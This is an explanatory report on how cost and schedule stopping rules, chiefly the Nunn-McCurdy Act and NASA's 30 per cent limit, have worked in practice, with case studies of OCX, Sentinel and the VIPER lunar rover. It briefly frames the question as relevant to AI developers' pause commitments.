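# Do precommitted stopping criteria end failing state technology programmes? The record in defence, space, fusion and computing, and what it implies for AI pause commitments

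## What counts as a precommitted stopping criterion, and when has it triggered?

A precommitted stopping criterion is a condition, written down before anyone knows how a programme will turn out, that should stop the programme if met, or at least force somebody to decide whether to stop it. The usual conditions are exceeding a cost limit, missing a milestone or failing a test. Governments attach them to weapons, rockets, fusion machines and computer systems, which take years to build and often cost far more than first estimated. AI developers have since made similar promises to pause if their models become too dangerous. Whether such conditions work is partly an empirical question about how often programmes end after meeting one.

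Much of the vocabulary of precommitted stopping criteria comes from two American laws. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 covers cost growth in major weapons programmes, and a 2005 law covers cost growth at NASA.

### The terms

Large programmes move through phases, from early design to construction, testing and use. To get money or permission for the next phase, a programme must pass a *review gate*, a scheduled decision point between phases. NASA calls its gates "key decision points". At key decision point C, senior officials decide whether a project may go beyond preliminary design, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office (the audit arm of Congress). The officials also set the *baseline* at this point, which is the approved estimate of cost, schedule and performance against which auditors measure later growth. The 2014 baseline for the Space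 Launch System, NASA's large Moon rocket, put the cost of development at $7.02 billion.

A *breach* is the crossing of a threshold that the criterion names. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the Moon rocket would be in breach at about $9.1 billion. *Rebaselining* means replacing the baseline with a new, usually higher one, so that growth starts again from zero. If NASA reset the rocket's baseline to $9 billion, the next breach would not come until $11.7 billion. (Replanning is milder: the project changes its plans and keeps its baseline.)

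*Certification* is an official's formal statement that a programme in breach should continue, as when the Secretary of Defense writes to Congress that an over-budget satellite is essential to national security. It works as a waiver, which NASA's project rules define as a documented authorisation releasing a programme from a requirement. *Termination* is the end of a programme before it delivers what officials approved. The US Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter ended that way in 2008, soon after a breach.

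A review gate has a set date, but it becomes a stopping criterion only when someone has written down beforehand what counts as failing it. NASA also has a "termination review", a special meeting on whether to continue a project. Its rules list circumstances that could lead to one, such as a project's expected inability to meet its commitments. The definition sets no numerical threshold for any of them, so whoever calls the meeting has a great deal of discretion.

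### Three strengths of criterion

The strictest kind of criterion cuts off funding unless someone acts. NASA's, in the *Baselines and cost controls* section of the U.S. Code, applies to programmes with a life-cycle cost above $250 million. If NASA's head determines that development will cost over 30 per cent more than the baseline, the restriction begins eighteen months after the agency reports this to Congress. From then on, NASA may spend money on the programme only to close it down, unless Congress has authorised continuation by law.

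Under that rule, the programme ends if Congress does nothing. But the same subsection makes the rule much weaker by counting any appropriation for the specific programme after the report as authorisation. Because Congress votes on appropriations every year, an ordinary budget line can satisfy the rule without any member voting on whether the programme should continue despite its overrun.

A criterion of middling strength stops the programme unless an official certifies it. The weapons law has one for "critical" breaches, in which unit cost has grown at least 25 per cent over the current baseline or 50 per cent over the original. The Secretary of Defense, in the words of the U.S. Code, "shall terminate the program unless" a written certification reaches Congress within 60 days of the due date of the programme's cost report. The Secretary must certify five things:

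- the programme is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would do the job acceptably;
- the new cost estimate is reasonable;
- the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its management can control the cost.

Here too the default is termination, but the Secretary, who heads the department buying the weapon, can reverse it with one signature. If the programme survives, the Secretary must generally restructure it, withdraw its most recent milestone approval and require it to obtain a new one.

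The weakest kind of criterion only requires a report or a review. When a programme's costs grow by 15 per cent or its schedule slips by six months, NASA must explain the overrun or delay to Congress and, if it intends to continue, analyse the alternatives within six months. The weapons law's lower tier, a "significant" breach, applies when costs reach 15 per cent over the current baseline or 30 per cent over the original, and it requires only a report to Congress.

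The Nunn-McCurdy Act combines rules of different strengths, and only some of them could end a programme. Under the U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* section, the Pentagon may not commit funds to a major contract if the required report or certification fails to arrive.

### The chain from threshold to stop

For a criterion to end a programme, six things must happen in order: the programme crosses the threshold, someone measures the crossing, someone reports it, someone with authority decides to stop, the work stops, and it does not restart. If any step fails, the programme continues.

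Some programmes have no threshold to breach. NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which pays companies to fly astronauts, never set a cost or schedule baseline. The Missile Defense Agency's programmes did not report Nunn-McCurdy breaches when GAO compiled *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), and smaller weapons programmes also fall outside the law. A threshold can also miss cost growth in individual items if it applies only to the group. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, reports that the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers showed procurement cost growth of 22.9 and 24.0 per cent without a breach, because the law applied to the class as a whole.

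Whether a programme breaches also depends on which costs are measured. The weapons law uses cost per unit. When GAO applied the law's percentage thresholds to research and development costs alone, it found 13 programmes that exceeded them but had not breached under the law. Managers can also change a programme to avoid a breach they expect. The manager of a Marine Corps attack helicopter programme reportedly said that the programme had cut its planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach".

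Whether a programme has breached a cost limit can depend on how the baseline is set, as NASA's Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, shows. In 2017 NASA replanned the programme around a later first flight and moved $889 million of booster and engine costs out of the first mission's account, on the ground that they belonged to other work, but left the baseline at $7.02 billion. NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, objected in *NASA's Management of Space Launch System Program Costs and Contracts* (2020) that the baseline should have been cut as well, to $6.13 billion. Both sides expected development to cost at least $8.75 billion by launch, which is growth of 25 per cent on NASA's baseline and 43 per cent on the inspector general's. Only the second figure exceeds the 30 per cent limit, which is backed by a funding cut-off.

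NASA did not accept that it had crossed the limit. GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2019) had already raised the same complaint, putting the cost growth at about $1.8 billion, compared with the roughly $1 billion NASA acknowledged. In June 2020 NASA recalculated with an adjusted baseline, got a figure above 30 per cent, and approved a new baseline. The auditors appear to be right that when work leaves the account, its budget should leave too, but the rocket programme continued even after they won the argument.

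The Pentagon could once avoid a breach even more simply, by revising the baseline before the breach occurred. Congress closed this loophole in 2006 by requiring costs to be measured against the original estimate as well. Of the 17 breaches in the cost reports for 2005, the first to reflect the change, 13 were breaches of the original baseline, and they appeared because the rule had changed, not because the programmes had suddenly got worse. The Pentagon can still reset the count after a critical breach, the one event that allows it to revise the original baseline.

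Reports can be late or missing. The Pentagon submitted no comprehensive annual cost reports during the presidential transitions of 2001 and 2009, which may have changed when breaches came to light. The Congressional Research Service calculates that, even on the normal timetable, up to 255 days can pass between a manager's reasonable belief that a critical breach has occurred and the Secretary's certification. Delay matters because nearly 40 per cent of the breaches that GAO examined came after the decision to start production, when there is less left to restructure. Senator John Tower complained in 1981, during debate on the original amendment, that such reporting came too late.

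Someone then has to decide whether to stop, and may choose to continue, for good or bad reasons. Even after a decision to stop, work can continue for a while. NASA's rule allows those eighteen months of spending before the prohibition takes effect, and the weapons law's funding freeze applies only to new commitments to major contracts.

The last step, what happens after a programme is terminated, gets the least attention. Ending a programme does not end the demand for what it was going to provide. Under the weapons law, a Secretary who terminates a programme must tell Congress how the department plans to meet any continuing need, so a successor is more or less expected. Something similar happened in space. Constellation, NASA's planned replacement for the Space Shuttle, ended in 2010 before its first mission. In the same year Congress directed NASA to build the Space Launch System and to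 reuse Constellation components where possible. NASA also kept the Orion crew capsule, which it had begun under Constellation in 2006, to fly on the new rocket.

### How often, out of what?

Suppose a government runs 40 programmes under one cost limit. Twenty exceed it, and sixteen of those report doing so. The government stops two of the sixteen under the rule, and later stops three more of them for other reasons, such as a change of president or a shrinking budget. How often did the rule work?

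| What one counts | Sum | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops under the rule, among programmes that crossed the limit | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Stops under the rule, among programmes that reported crossing it | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |
| Stops for any reason, among programmes that reported crossing it | 5 of 16 | 31% |

All three figures are correct. The trigger rate proper, meaning the share of breaches that led to a stop because of the criterion, is 10 per cent. But a researcher working from official reports never sees the four silent programmes, so the best obtainable figure is usually the second, which is a little too flattering. The 31 per cent answers a different question, namely how programmes fare after a breach. It is worth knowing, but it credits the rule with three terminations that it did not cause. (Dividing by all 40 gives 5 per cent, which mostly reflects how many programmes got into trouble in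 the first place.)

Real records leave just as much choice about what to count. For 1997 to 2009, GAO counted 134 major weapons programmes, of which 47 had at least one breach. Eighteen of the 47 breached more than once, which brought the total to 74 breaches, 39 of them critical. The termination rate depends on whether the unit is programmes, breaches or critical breaches. The Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, for example, had a significant breach in 2007 and a critical one in 2008, and then ended. That is one termination in two breaches, but one in one if the unit is programmes or critical breaches.

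The numerator of the trigger rate, the number of programmes ended because of a breach, is no more certain. GAO listed five other programmes that had breached and later ended, including the VH-71 presidential helicopter, and found it "unclear whether the breach precipitated the termination". The Congressional Research Service lists the VH-71 among programmes terminated "following" a critical breach. Both descriptions are accurate, but reading "following" as "because of" gives a higher trigger rate.

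A sample can also exclude the terminations it would need to count. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reports that 30 of 53 large NASA projects kept their development cost growth below the 15 per cent reporting threshold. The sample includes only projects that had finished development since 2009 or were in the final phase of development. A project that NASA cancelled halfway through development cannot be among them, so the figure is useful for studying overruns but not terminations.

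### What a count leaves out

A criterion may be effective without ever being triggered, which was the original hope for the weapons law. Representative David McCurdy assumed that senior Pentagon officials would ask whether a costlier programme was still worth having if they faced a bad reaction from Congress, the budget office or the public. The military's Joint Staff later added an early "trip wire", a review for some programmes whose cost estimates rise more than 10 per cent over the current baseline or 25 per cent over the original, so that managers could act before a critical breach. If such a threat works, the record of breaches will not include the programmes where it succeeded.

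Breaches became rarer. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives an average of about 5.7 a year for the thirteen years from 1997 and 2.4 a year for the ten years from 2012. Deterrence could explain the decline, but so could tighter budgets, better cost estimates and fewer new programmes. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service reported that few analysts credited the law with the decline in cost growth. The Marine Corps helicopter purchase was also a form of deterrence, though an unwanted one.

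Continuing a programme after a breach is not always a mistake. The Army cut its order for Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 30,000 rounds to 6,264 after reassessing how many it needed. The cost per shell rose by nearly 200 per cent, far beyond the critical threshold, because the fixed costs were spread over fewer shells. But the programme's total cost fell by 36 per cent, so stopping it for breaching a cost limit would have been perverse. A programme with a real overrun may also be worth finishing if the expected benefits justify the remaining spending.

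The Pentagon's summary for 2009 conveniently attributed the DDG-1000 destroyer's breach to a cut from ten ships to three, not to poor performance. But a root cause analysis of the same breach found that the programme also had to incorporate ten new technologies, four of which were immature when it began.

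## How often has the American law on weapons cost overruns ended a programme?

The Nunn-McCurdy Act has rarely ended a programme. The Pentagon reported 39 critical breaches of the Act between 1997 and 2009, and GAO found only two programmes that the Pentagon had declined to recertify. Extending the count towards 2026 gives roughly one termination for every fifteen critical breaches, but the later records are patchy, and it is often hard to tell whether a breach caused the termination that followed.

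### From overrun to certification

The act measures unit cost in two ways. One divides the total cost of development, procurement and construction by the number of units, and the other divides procurement cost alone. A breach is significant if either measure grows by at least 15 per cent over the current baseline or 30 per cent over the original one, and critical if it grows by at least 25 or 50 per cent respectively.

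According to the Congressional Research Service, a programme manager sends a unit cost report to the service's acquisition chief within 30 days of the end of each quarter, or immediately if the manager suspects a breach. If the acquisition chief agrees, Congress must normally receive notice within 45 days of the end of the quarter. The notice must name the people responsible for controlling the programme's costs.

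The Pentagon does not have to do anything more after a significant breach, but after a critical one it must find the root cause. It must also estimate what the programme would cost as it stands and with different requirements, what the alternatives would cost, and how much funding other programmes would lose to cover the overrun. The Secretary of Defense must then make the five-part certification within 60 days or terminate the programme.

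Most of the five findings are matters of judgement. The one about the new cost estimate relies on the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, the Pentagon's own cost-estimating office.

Besides restructuring a certified programme and withdrawing its milestone approval, the Pentagon must tell Congress which other programmes lost funding and hold regular reviews. The programme needs special permission to sign contracts until it gets a new approval.

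### What Congress changed

Congress had amended the act nine times by 2016, and some of the amendments loosened it. Under the 1982 version, a late report or certification froze all new commitments to the programme unless the armed services committees of both houses waived the freeze. In 1989 Congress limited the freeze to major contracts and had it end 30 session days after the late document arrived. The maximum time between the end of the quarter and the Secretary's certification also grew, from 97 days in 1983 to 195 by 2016.

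Two later amendments closed loopholes. The 2006 defence act added the original baseline, which by the Pentagon's count put 11 more programmes in significant breach. In 2009 Congress made termination the default after a critical breach, partly because members worried that programmes with chronic overruns kept surviving. It also added the finding about priority over other programmes. The other four findings date from Senator Sam Nunn's original one-year amendment of 1981.

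### The count to 2009

GAO's 2011 study, still the fullest count, recorded 74 breaches in 47 programmes. Eighteen of those programmes breached more than once and account for 45 of the breaches. The Space Based Infrared System High, a missile-warning satellite programme, breached four times, and seven others, including the F-35 fighter, breached three times. The Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter was the only one of the 18 that the Pentagon did not recertify after a critical breach.

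The helicopter's cost estimate had assumed that the Army could use an airframe that Bell Helicopter was already building for commercial customers. The commercial business did not materialise, so the estimate proved wrong. Congress learned of the critical breach in July 2008, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, John Young, cancelled the programme shortly afterwards. Army Secretary Pete Geren said that the cost and schedule that had led the Army to choose Bell were "no longer valid", and that the Army would look for another way to meet the need.

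The other programme was Navy Area missile defence, a ship-based system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Pentagon cancelled in December 2001. Analysts and officials told the Congressional Research Service that it was the first programme they could recall ending because of a breach, though the act was by then 19 years old. The Pentagon said the cancellation came only "in part" from the breach, and GAO also cites poor performance and the prospect of further overruns and delays.

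The five other programmes, whose ends GAO could not tie to a breach, were:

- the Advanced Seal Delivery System, a small submarine for Navy commandos;
- the Army Tactical Missile System-BAT, an anti-armour weapon;
- the Comanche reconnaissance helicopter;
- Land Warrior, a set of electronics for infantry soldiers;
- the VH-71 presidential helicopter.

The act ended between 2 and 7 of the 47 programmes (4 to 15 per cent), depending on whether the breach was decisive in none or all of the five cases.

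### The count since then

The Congressional Research Service counts 24 critical breaches from 2007 to mid-2015 and names three programmes that ended after such a breach: the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the VH-71 and the Ground Mobile Radio. The last, a vehicle radio in the Joint Tactical Radio System family, had a breach in 2007 and a critical one in 2011. Three other programmes had critical breaches in 2011, but the Service does not attribute any cancellation to those breaches.

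Some of these breaches are weak evidence about whether a programme deserved to survive. The only breach in 2012 arose because Congress reclassified the military's satellite-launching programme as a major acquisition, which put it in breach at once. Other breaches suggest that certification had not solved the problem. The Navy's Remote Minehunting System had a breach in 2009, continued, and had a critical breach in 2015.

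The figures after 2015 are less complete. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2025 that there were 12 critical breaches in the ten years from 2012. Five are in the earlier list. The briefing gives no outcomes for the other seven, but one was the GPS control system OCX, which the Pentagon certified. The Sentinel missile had a critical breach in 2024. There may have been others, since the Pentagon issued no comprehensive cost reports for fiscal 2024 (GAO, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, 2026).

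| Period | Critical breaches | Programmes that ended after one |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 39 | Navy Area, Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, VH-71 (cause unclear) |
| 2010 to mid-2015 | 13 | Ground Mobile Radio |
| Mid-2015 to 2021 | 7 | Unknown for six; OCX certified |
| 2024 | 1 known | None; Sentinel certified |

That makes four terminations after about 60 critical breaches, or 7 per cent. The rate is 3 per cent if we count only the two programmes in GAO's study that the Pentagon declined to recertify. Even if all six untraced breaches had also ended their programmes, the rate would be 17 per cent.

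The 2009 presumption of termination does not seem to have made much difference. The two clearest cases came before it. The Congressional Research Service lists 20 critical breaches from 2009 to mid-2015 and links only the radio's to a termination. (The VH-71 is not among the 20 because the Service dates its breach to 2008.) The numbers are too small to rule out an effect, but one might have expected a visible effect from a rule that the Secretary "shall terminate".

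### OCX

The Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) was a ground system for controlling GPS satellites, with better protection against jamming and hacking. Raytheon won the contract in 2010 and was supposed to deliver it in 2016, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Force cancels contract with RTX for next-gen ground segment*.

The Pentagon knew OCX was in trouble well before the formal breach. After a review in December 2015, Frank Kendall, its acquisition chief, put the programme under quarterly scrutiny. The Senate then passed a defence bill that would withhold OCX's funding pending a certification. On 30 June 2016 the Secretary of the Air Force declared a critical breach (Inside GNSS, *Air Force Declares Nunn-McCurdy Breach on the New GPS Operational Control System*, 2016).

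Kendall certified the programme on the Secretary of Defense's behalf on 12 October. Breaking Defense (2016) called OCX "the most screwed up program in the Air Force" but reported that there had been "little doubt" it would survive. GPS World's *DOD certifies GPS OCX program to Congress* reported that officials had considered termination and judged it "simply unworkable" because a new ground system would take too long to design and field.

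The restructuring was also slow. The Pentagon set a new working plan in April 2017 but did not restore the programme's milestone approval and adopt a new official baseline until 27 September 2018, almost two years after certification. By then, OCX had gone through 95 independent reviews, according to the Department of Defense's *OCX December 2018 SAR* (2019). GAO put the programme's cost growth since 2012 at $2.5 billion.

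The new plan appeared to work at first. The Department of Defense's *OCX December 2019 SAR*, its regular cost report to Congress, described the programme as "performing well" and still the most cost-effective option. But in May 2025 OCX needed another new schedule. Two months later the Space Force granted several waivers, accepted the system from Raytheon and began testing it with the rest of the GPS network. According to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026), the tests exposed problems that would have put existing civilian and military GPS services at risk.

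In autumn 2025 the Space Force ran two parallel studies of cost and schedule, one for finishing OCX and one for upgrading the old control system to do the same job. Finishing OCX carried much more schedule risk. The Pentagon cancelled OCX on 17 April 2026.

The programme had cost about $6.27 billion by January 2026, against an earlier projection of $3.7 billion. GAO, which converts costs to 2025 dollars, puts the spending at more than $7 billion. The Space Force had planned to request about $332 million more for fiscal 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges*.

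OCX ended because it failed in testing and an alternative now existed, not because it crossed a cost threshold. Over ten years the Space Force had gradually improved the old control system because OCX was late, and those improvements produced the alternative that officials could not find in 2016. Kendall's 2016 finding may well have been correct at the time. The act's weakness is that it requires a finding on alternatives only at a critical breach, when a programme that has absorbed the available money for years is unlikely to have a ready competitor.

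A further overrun might not have forced a second finding either. Since the 1985 defence act, the law's reporting requirements have not applied to programmes that have spent 90 per cent of their planned money, and OCX had passed that point before it ended.

### Sentinel

Sentinel is the intercontinental ballistic missile that will replace the roughly 50-year-old Minuteman III. The Air Force reported a critical breach in January 2024, and the Pentagon certified the programme that July. *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026) gives the current estimated cost as at least $141 billion. The usual figure for the increase is 81 per cent, which implies a starting estimate of about $78 billion.

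Officials blame the construction work, not the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure but found that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025, after certification, it decided to dig new silos instead. It now plans 450, one for each active Minuteman silo. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that up to 120 of them may be on land the Air Force does not yet own.

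So the programme that continues differs a lot from the one the Pentagon certified. This matters because the certification included a finding that the new cost estimate was reasonable. Two years later, GAO still considered it unclear whether the breach review's cost and schedule estimates were reliable.

The withdrawal of Sentinel's milestone approval led the Air Force to reopen the design of the launch facilities and change its flight tests so that it learns about the missile sooner. The first five flights will launch from a pad above ground, beginning in 2027, and the first launch from a silo should come in mid-2030. GAO has described the breach as an opportunity to fix long-standing problems, including faulty performance requirements. But in January 2026 only four of the missile system's 15 critical technologies were mature, and programmers had written about 18 per cent of the software.

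By early December 2026 Sentinel was still waiting for a new approval to enter full development. The Air Force had said in February that it expected the decision by the end of the year and the first deployments in the early 2030s (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). The approval was close on 5 December (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*).

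The Pentagon withdrew Sentinel's baselines along with its milestone approval, so for more than two years there has been no current baseline for measuring a further overrun. The new approval will set one. If the new baseline is $141 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, the next critical breach will come at about $176 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

### When unit cost misleads

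Some breaches, like the Excalibur shell's, don't mark a failing programme, which makes a low termination rate less troubling. Suppose the Pentagon plans to buy 100 aircraft for $10 billion, of which $5 billion pays for development and the rest for building them at $50 million each. If it then cuts the order to 60, development still costs $5 billion and each aircraft still costs $50 million to build, so the total falls to $8 billion. But the cost per aircraft, including development, rises from $100 million to $133 million. That 33 per cent increase is enough for a critical breach.

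The same arithmetic can hide a real overrun. If development costs $8 billion instead of $5 billion, but the Pentagon raises its order to 150 aircraft, the cost per aircraft barely changes.

| | Original plan | Smaller order | Overrun with larger order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 100 | 60 | 150 |
| Development | $5 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| Building each aircraft | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
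| Total cost | $10 billion | $8 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Cost per aircraft | $100 million | $133 million | $103 million |
| Growth in unit cost | – | 33% | 3% |

The Small Diameter Bomb resembled the case in the middle column. The Pentagon cut its order from 24,000 to 12,600, and the price of buying each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. The programme still had a significant breach, because its unit cost including development rose by 17 per cent.

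Congress dealt with part of this problem in the 2012 defence act. A programme can now keep its milestone approval after a critical breach if, without the change in quantity, its unit cost would have grown by no more than 5 per cent over the current baseline or 10 per cent over the original. The change must not be a response to rising costs, delays or trouble meeting requirements. The aircraft in the example would qualify if the order shrank because fewer aircraft were needed, but the Secretary would still have to certify the programme.

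That last condition is necessary because programmes also often cut the order to cope with an overrun. Of the 41 cases in which GAO found a change in quantity behind the rise in unit cost, 26 involved a reduction. Programmes can also blame quantity too readily. The Army attributed the 2009 breach of its Apache Block III helicopter mainly to the addition of 56 newly built aircraft, which cost more than upgraded ones. Pentagon cost estimates indicated that the programme would have had a critical breach even without the new aircraft.

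### Should the law end more programmes?

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, thinks the act has become a "box-checking exercise". In *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, it complains that only four of 37 programmes in breach since 2007 were terminated through the act. The 37 are actually breaches, which fell on 31 programmes, and the fourth termination appears to be Navy Area, which ended in 2001, before the period counted. But three programmes out of 31 is almost the same rate, so the complaint is still valid.

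POGO wants Congress to make four changes:

- shorten the time between a breach and the notice to Congress;
- let the Secretary apply the thresholds to individual production units, such as single ships;
- count operating and support costs, which make up about two-thirds of a weapon's lifetime cost;
- require Congress's explicit approval for a programme to continue after a critical breach, or after some number of them.

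The first three would reveal more overruns, or reveal them sooner. Only the fourth would change who decides, and it is the most likely to affect the number of terminations. Its effect would depend heavily on how "explicit" is defined, since NASA's comparable rule accepts an ordinary appropriation as approval.

The Pentagon argues against notifying Congress sooner because early signs of a breach can be wrong. Even when they are right, senior officials may still be able to cut costs or shrink the programme before it crosses the threshold. Requiring them to report every warning to Congress could take away that chance.

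A broader defence of the act is that it was never meant to end programmes. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a reporting law, which some analysts consider effective in that role. Nunn said of the acquisition system in 1981, "If the system does not work, then, of course, we should know". By that standard OCX and Sentinel count as successes of a sort, because Congress learned of the overruns and the Pentagon had to restructure both programmes. The argument has been weaker since 2009, when Congress went beyond reporting and wrote that the Secretary "shall terminate" a programme that does not qualify for certification.

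There is also a case for certifying many of the programmes that breach. GAO reported in 2008 that initial estimates of development costs were often too low, in some cases by 30 to 40 per cent. A breach may then mainly reflect the low estimate, and the weapon can still be worth buying at its true price. But Congress learns that price only after the Pentagon has spent years and billions of dollars on the weapon, when fewer alternatives remain.

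The defence act for fiscal 2026 does not seem to have changed any of this. GAO's summary of its acquisition reforms covers faster delivery, more competition, commercial buying and managing weapons in portfolios. The summary mentions none of POGO's proposals and no change to the Nunn-McCurdy thresholds or the Secretary's power to certify.

More large programmes are falling outside the act. The Pentagon increasingly uses a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, meant to produce prototypes or usable weapons within five years. Federal law excludes these programmes from the definition of a major defence programme, whatever they cost, and so from the Nunn-McCurdy thresholds. In 2026, GAO examined 23 of the most expensive, with planned spending of at least $49 billion. Seven had joined the fast track since GAO's previous review.

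## Has NASA's 30 per cent rule ended missions?

NASA has cancelled at least one mission, a lunar rover called VIPER, after its cost passed the 30 per cent limit. But a tight budget was probably the deciding factor, and NASA now plans to fly the rover in 2027. The Orion crew capsule and the James Webb Space Telescope exceeded the limit by more, but both flew.

### From the manager's warning to the ban

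Congress wrote the rule into the NASA Authorization Act of 2005. Under the U.S. Code, a programme's manager must tell the head of NASA immediately if development looks likely to cost at least 15 per cent more than the baseline, and must explain why in writing within 30 days. The head of NASA then has 30 days to decide whether the manager is right and another 15 to report to Congress. If costs will grow by more than 30 per cent, the ban on further spending begins eighteen months after that report. So about 20 months can pass between the manager's warning and the ban, which is normally long enough for Congress to pass a budget that lifts the ban.

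According to GAO's 2026 review, NASA starts a rebaselining when estimated development cost reaches 30 per cent over the baseline. The default under this policy is to continue the project with a new baseline, whereas the default under the law at the same threshold is to stop spending unless Congress acts.

Projects must also pass NASA's key decision points. At point D, the first after the baseline, officials decide whether the project may start assembly and testing. NASA's associate administrator decides for projects above $2 billion, and the head of the relevant directorate decides for cheaper ones. Termination reviews are separate and normally discretionary, but officials said that cost growth above 30 per cent had automatically triggered one for VIPER.

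### VIPER

NASA designed the Volatiles Investigating Polar Exploration Rover to spend 100 days near the Moon's south pole, looking for water ice with a one-metre drill. In 2019 NASA expected it to cost $250 million. By the time NASA confirmed the mission in 2021, the cost had risen to $433.5 million, partly because the rover had become more capable. That 73 per cent increase did not count towards any threshold, because NASA did not set the baseline until it confirmed the mission.

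After confirmation, suppliers repeatedly delivered key components late. Joel Kearns, a NASA science official, told reporters that many of these parts went deep inside the rover, which engineers had to build from the inside out, so each late part delayed the rest of the assembly (SpaceNews).

The lander was late as well. NASA had hired the company Astrobotic to deliver VIPER on its new Griffin lander, and then paid for extra tests of Griffin's engines. In August 2023 VIPER passed key decision point D with a cost increase of $71.9 million, according to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024). This put the rover 17 per cent over its baseline, enough to require a report to Congress but well short of the 30 per cent limit.

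By mid-2024 NASA expected Griffin to be ready no earlier than September 2025 and the rover to cost $609.6 million, 41 per cent over the baseline. NASA held the termination review in June and announced the cancellation on 17 July. The rover was complete but had just begun its environmental tests. NASA had spent about $450 million on it and expected to save at least $84 million by stopping.

None of these figures includes the lander. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Cancels VIPER Lunar Rover* notes that NASA's inspector general had criticised the omission in 2022. It also sits awkwardly with the 2005 law, which defines development cost as all costs up to operational readiness "without regard to funding source or management control". Including the lander would have changed the timing of the breach:

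| | Rover | Growth | Lander contract | Growth, rover and lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At confirmation, 2021 | $433.5 million | – | $199.5 million | – |
| Key decision point D, August 2023 | $505.4 million | 17% | $322 million | 31% |
| Termination review, June 2024 | $609.6 million | 41% | $322 million | 47% |

On the combined figures, VIPER had already passed the 30 per cent threshold when NASA approved the start of assembly and testing. A termination review then would have come ten months earlier, when NASA could have saved more by stopping.

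### Was it sensible to cancel a finished rover?

Nicky Fox, the head of NASA's science directorate, said that finishing VIPER would have meant cancelling or disrupting other missions in Commercial Lunar Payload Services, the scheme through which NASA pays companies to deliver its equipment to the Moon. Kearns added that the $609.6 million estimate was probably too low, since environmental tests usually uncover problems. If the rover missed November 2025, it would have to wait another nine to twelve months for the right sunlight at the landing site.

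The Space Review's *Snakebit rover* interprets NASA's case as an appeal to the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something because of what one has already spent on it. NASA was right that the $450 million was gone either way. The decision should depend on the *go-forward cost*, the money still to be spent, and on what that money will buy.

But VIPER's defenders can also use this argument. The $450 million had bought a complete rover, so NASA could have the whole mission for a fairly small further sum, about $160 million if past spending is subtracted from the forecast. NASA gave a lower figure for the saving, presumably because it would have to pay some of those costs anyway. It also kept the $322 million Griffin contract and planned to land a dead weight in the rover's place, so cancelling VIPER saved nothing on the lander.

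Scientists objected that for years no other mission would be able to study ice in the permanently shadowed craters as well as VIPER could. NASA answered that other landers and orbiters would do much of the same science, but conceded that it might not have another rover with VIPER's mobility until the vehicle it was planning for astronauts arrived late in the decade.

Whether NASA chose well depends mostly on how much more VIPER would have cost and how valuable the other deliveries were. I would not put much weight on the $84 million, because it was a minimum based on testing going smoothly.

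### The rule or the budget?

The 30 per cent threshold brought forward the decision to cancel VIPER. The mission's delays had built up in small steps, none of which was an obvious point to stop, and the review made NASA consider the total. NASA cancelled the mission within weeks.

The legal ban on spending played no part in the cancellation. If NASA had reported the breach to Congress in June 2024, the ban would have begun in December 2025, three months after the planned launch. The 2005 law requires Congress's consent to continue a programme, but NASA in effect sought consent to cancel this one, by telling Congress's appropriations committees what it intended and waiting for their response.

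The budget explains NASA's decision. Its science funding for 2024 was about $1 billion below the request, after the White House and House Republicans agreed to limit federal spending. The shortage also affected projects that had not crossed any threshold. NASA was already looking for a cheaper way to return rock samples from Mars, a mission for which it had not yet set a baseline.

So NASA probably made its decision on VIPER when it did because of the threshold, but chose the outcome because of its budget. With more money, it might well have given the mission a new baseline, as it had for other projects.

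### VIPER's second chance

After protests from scientists and Congress, NASA paid to finish VIPER's vibration, acoustic and thermal tests, and the rover passed them all. NASA also invited outside organisations to take over the mission at no further cost to the agency. It received 11 responses but chose none.

In September 2025 NASA awarded Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, a contract worth up to $190 million, but did not commit to flying the VIPER rover, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *VIPER Might Have A New Ride to the Moon on Blue Origin*. Blue Origin would first work out how to carry the rover on its Blue Moon Mark 1 lander and unload it on the Moon. NASA would decide whether to take up the option for delivery only after seeing that design and the result of the first Mark 1 landing mission, according to GovConWire.

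Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, which was supposed to launch that first mission in autumn 2026, exploded on the pad in late May. Lapointe (2026), in *New Glenn Explosion Just Gave NASA a Headache It Doesn't Have Time For*, reported that New Glenn might not fly again for more than a year and that NASA wanted to launch the lander on a different rocket. In October, NASA still had VIPER scheduled for 2027, according to Xinhua's *NASA advances lunar rover development for future Moon Base* (2026).

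If NASA takes up the delivery option, it will have paid for two landers to deliver one rover, and the new contract could cost more than twice the $84 million that the agency expected to save. The original plan might also have become more expensive, so the cost comparison is a little unfair.

### The projects that carried on

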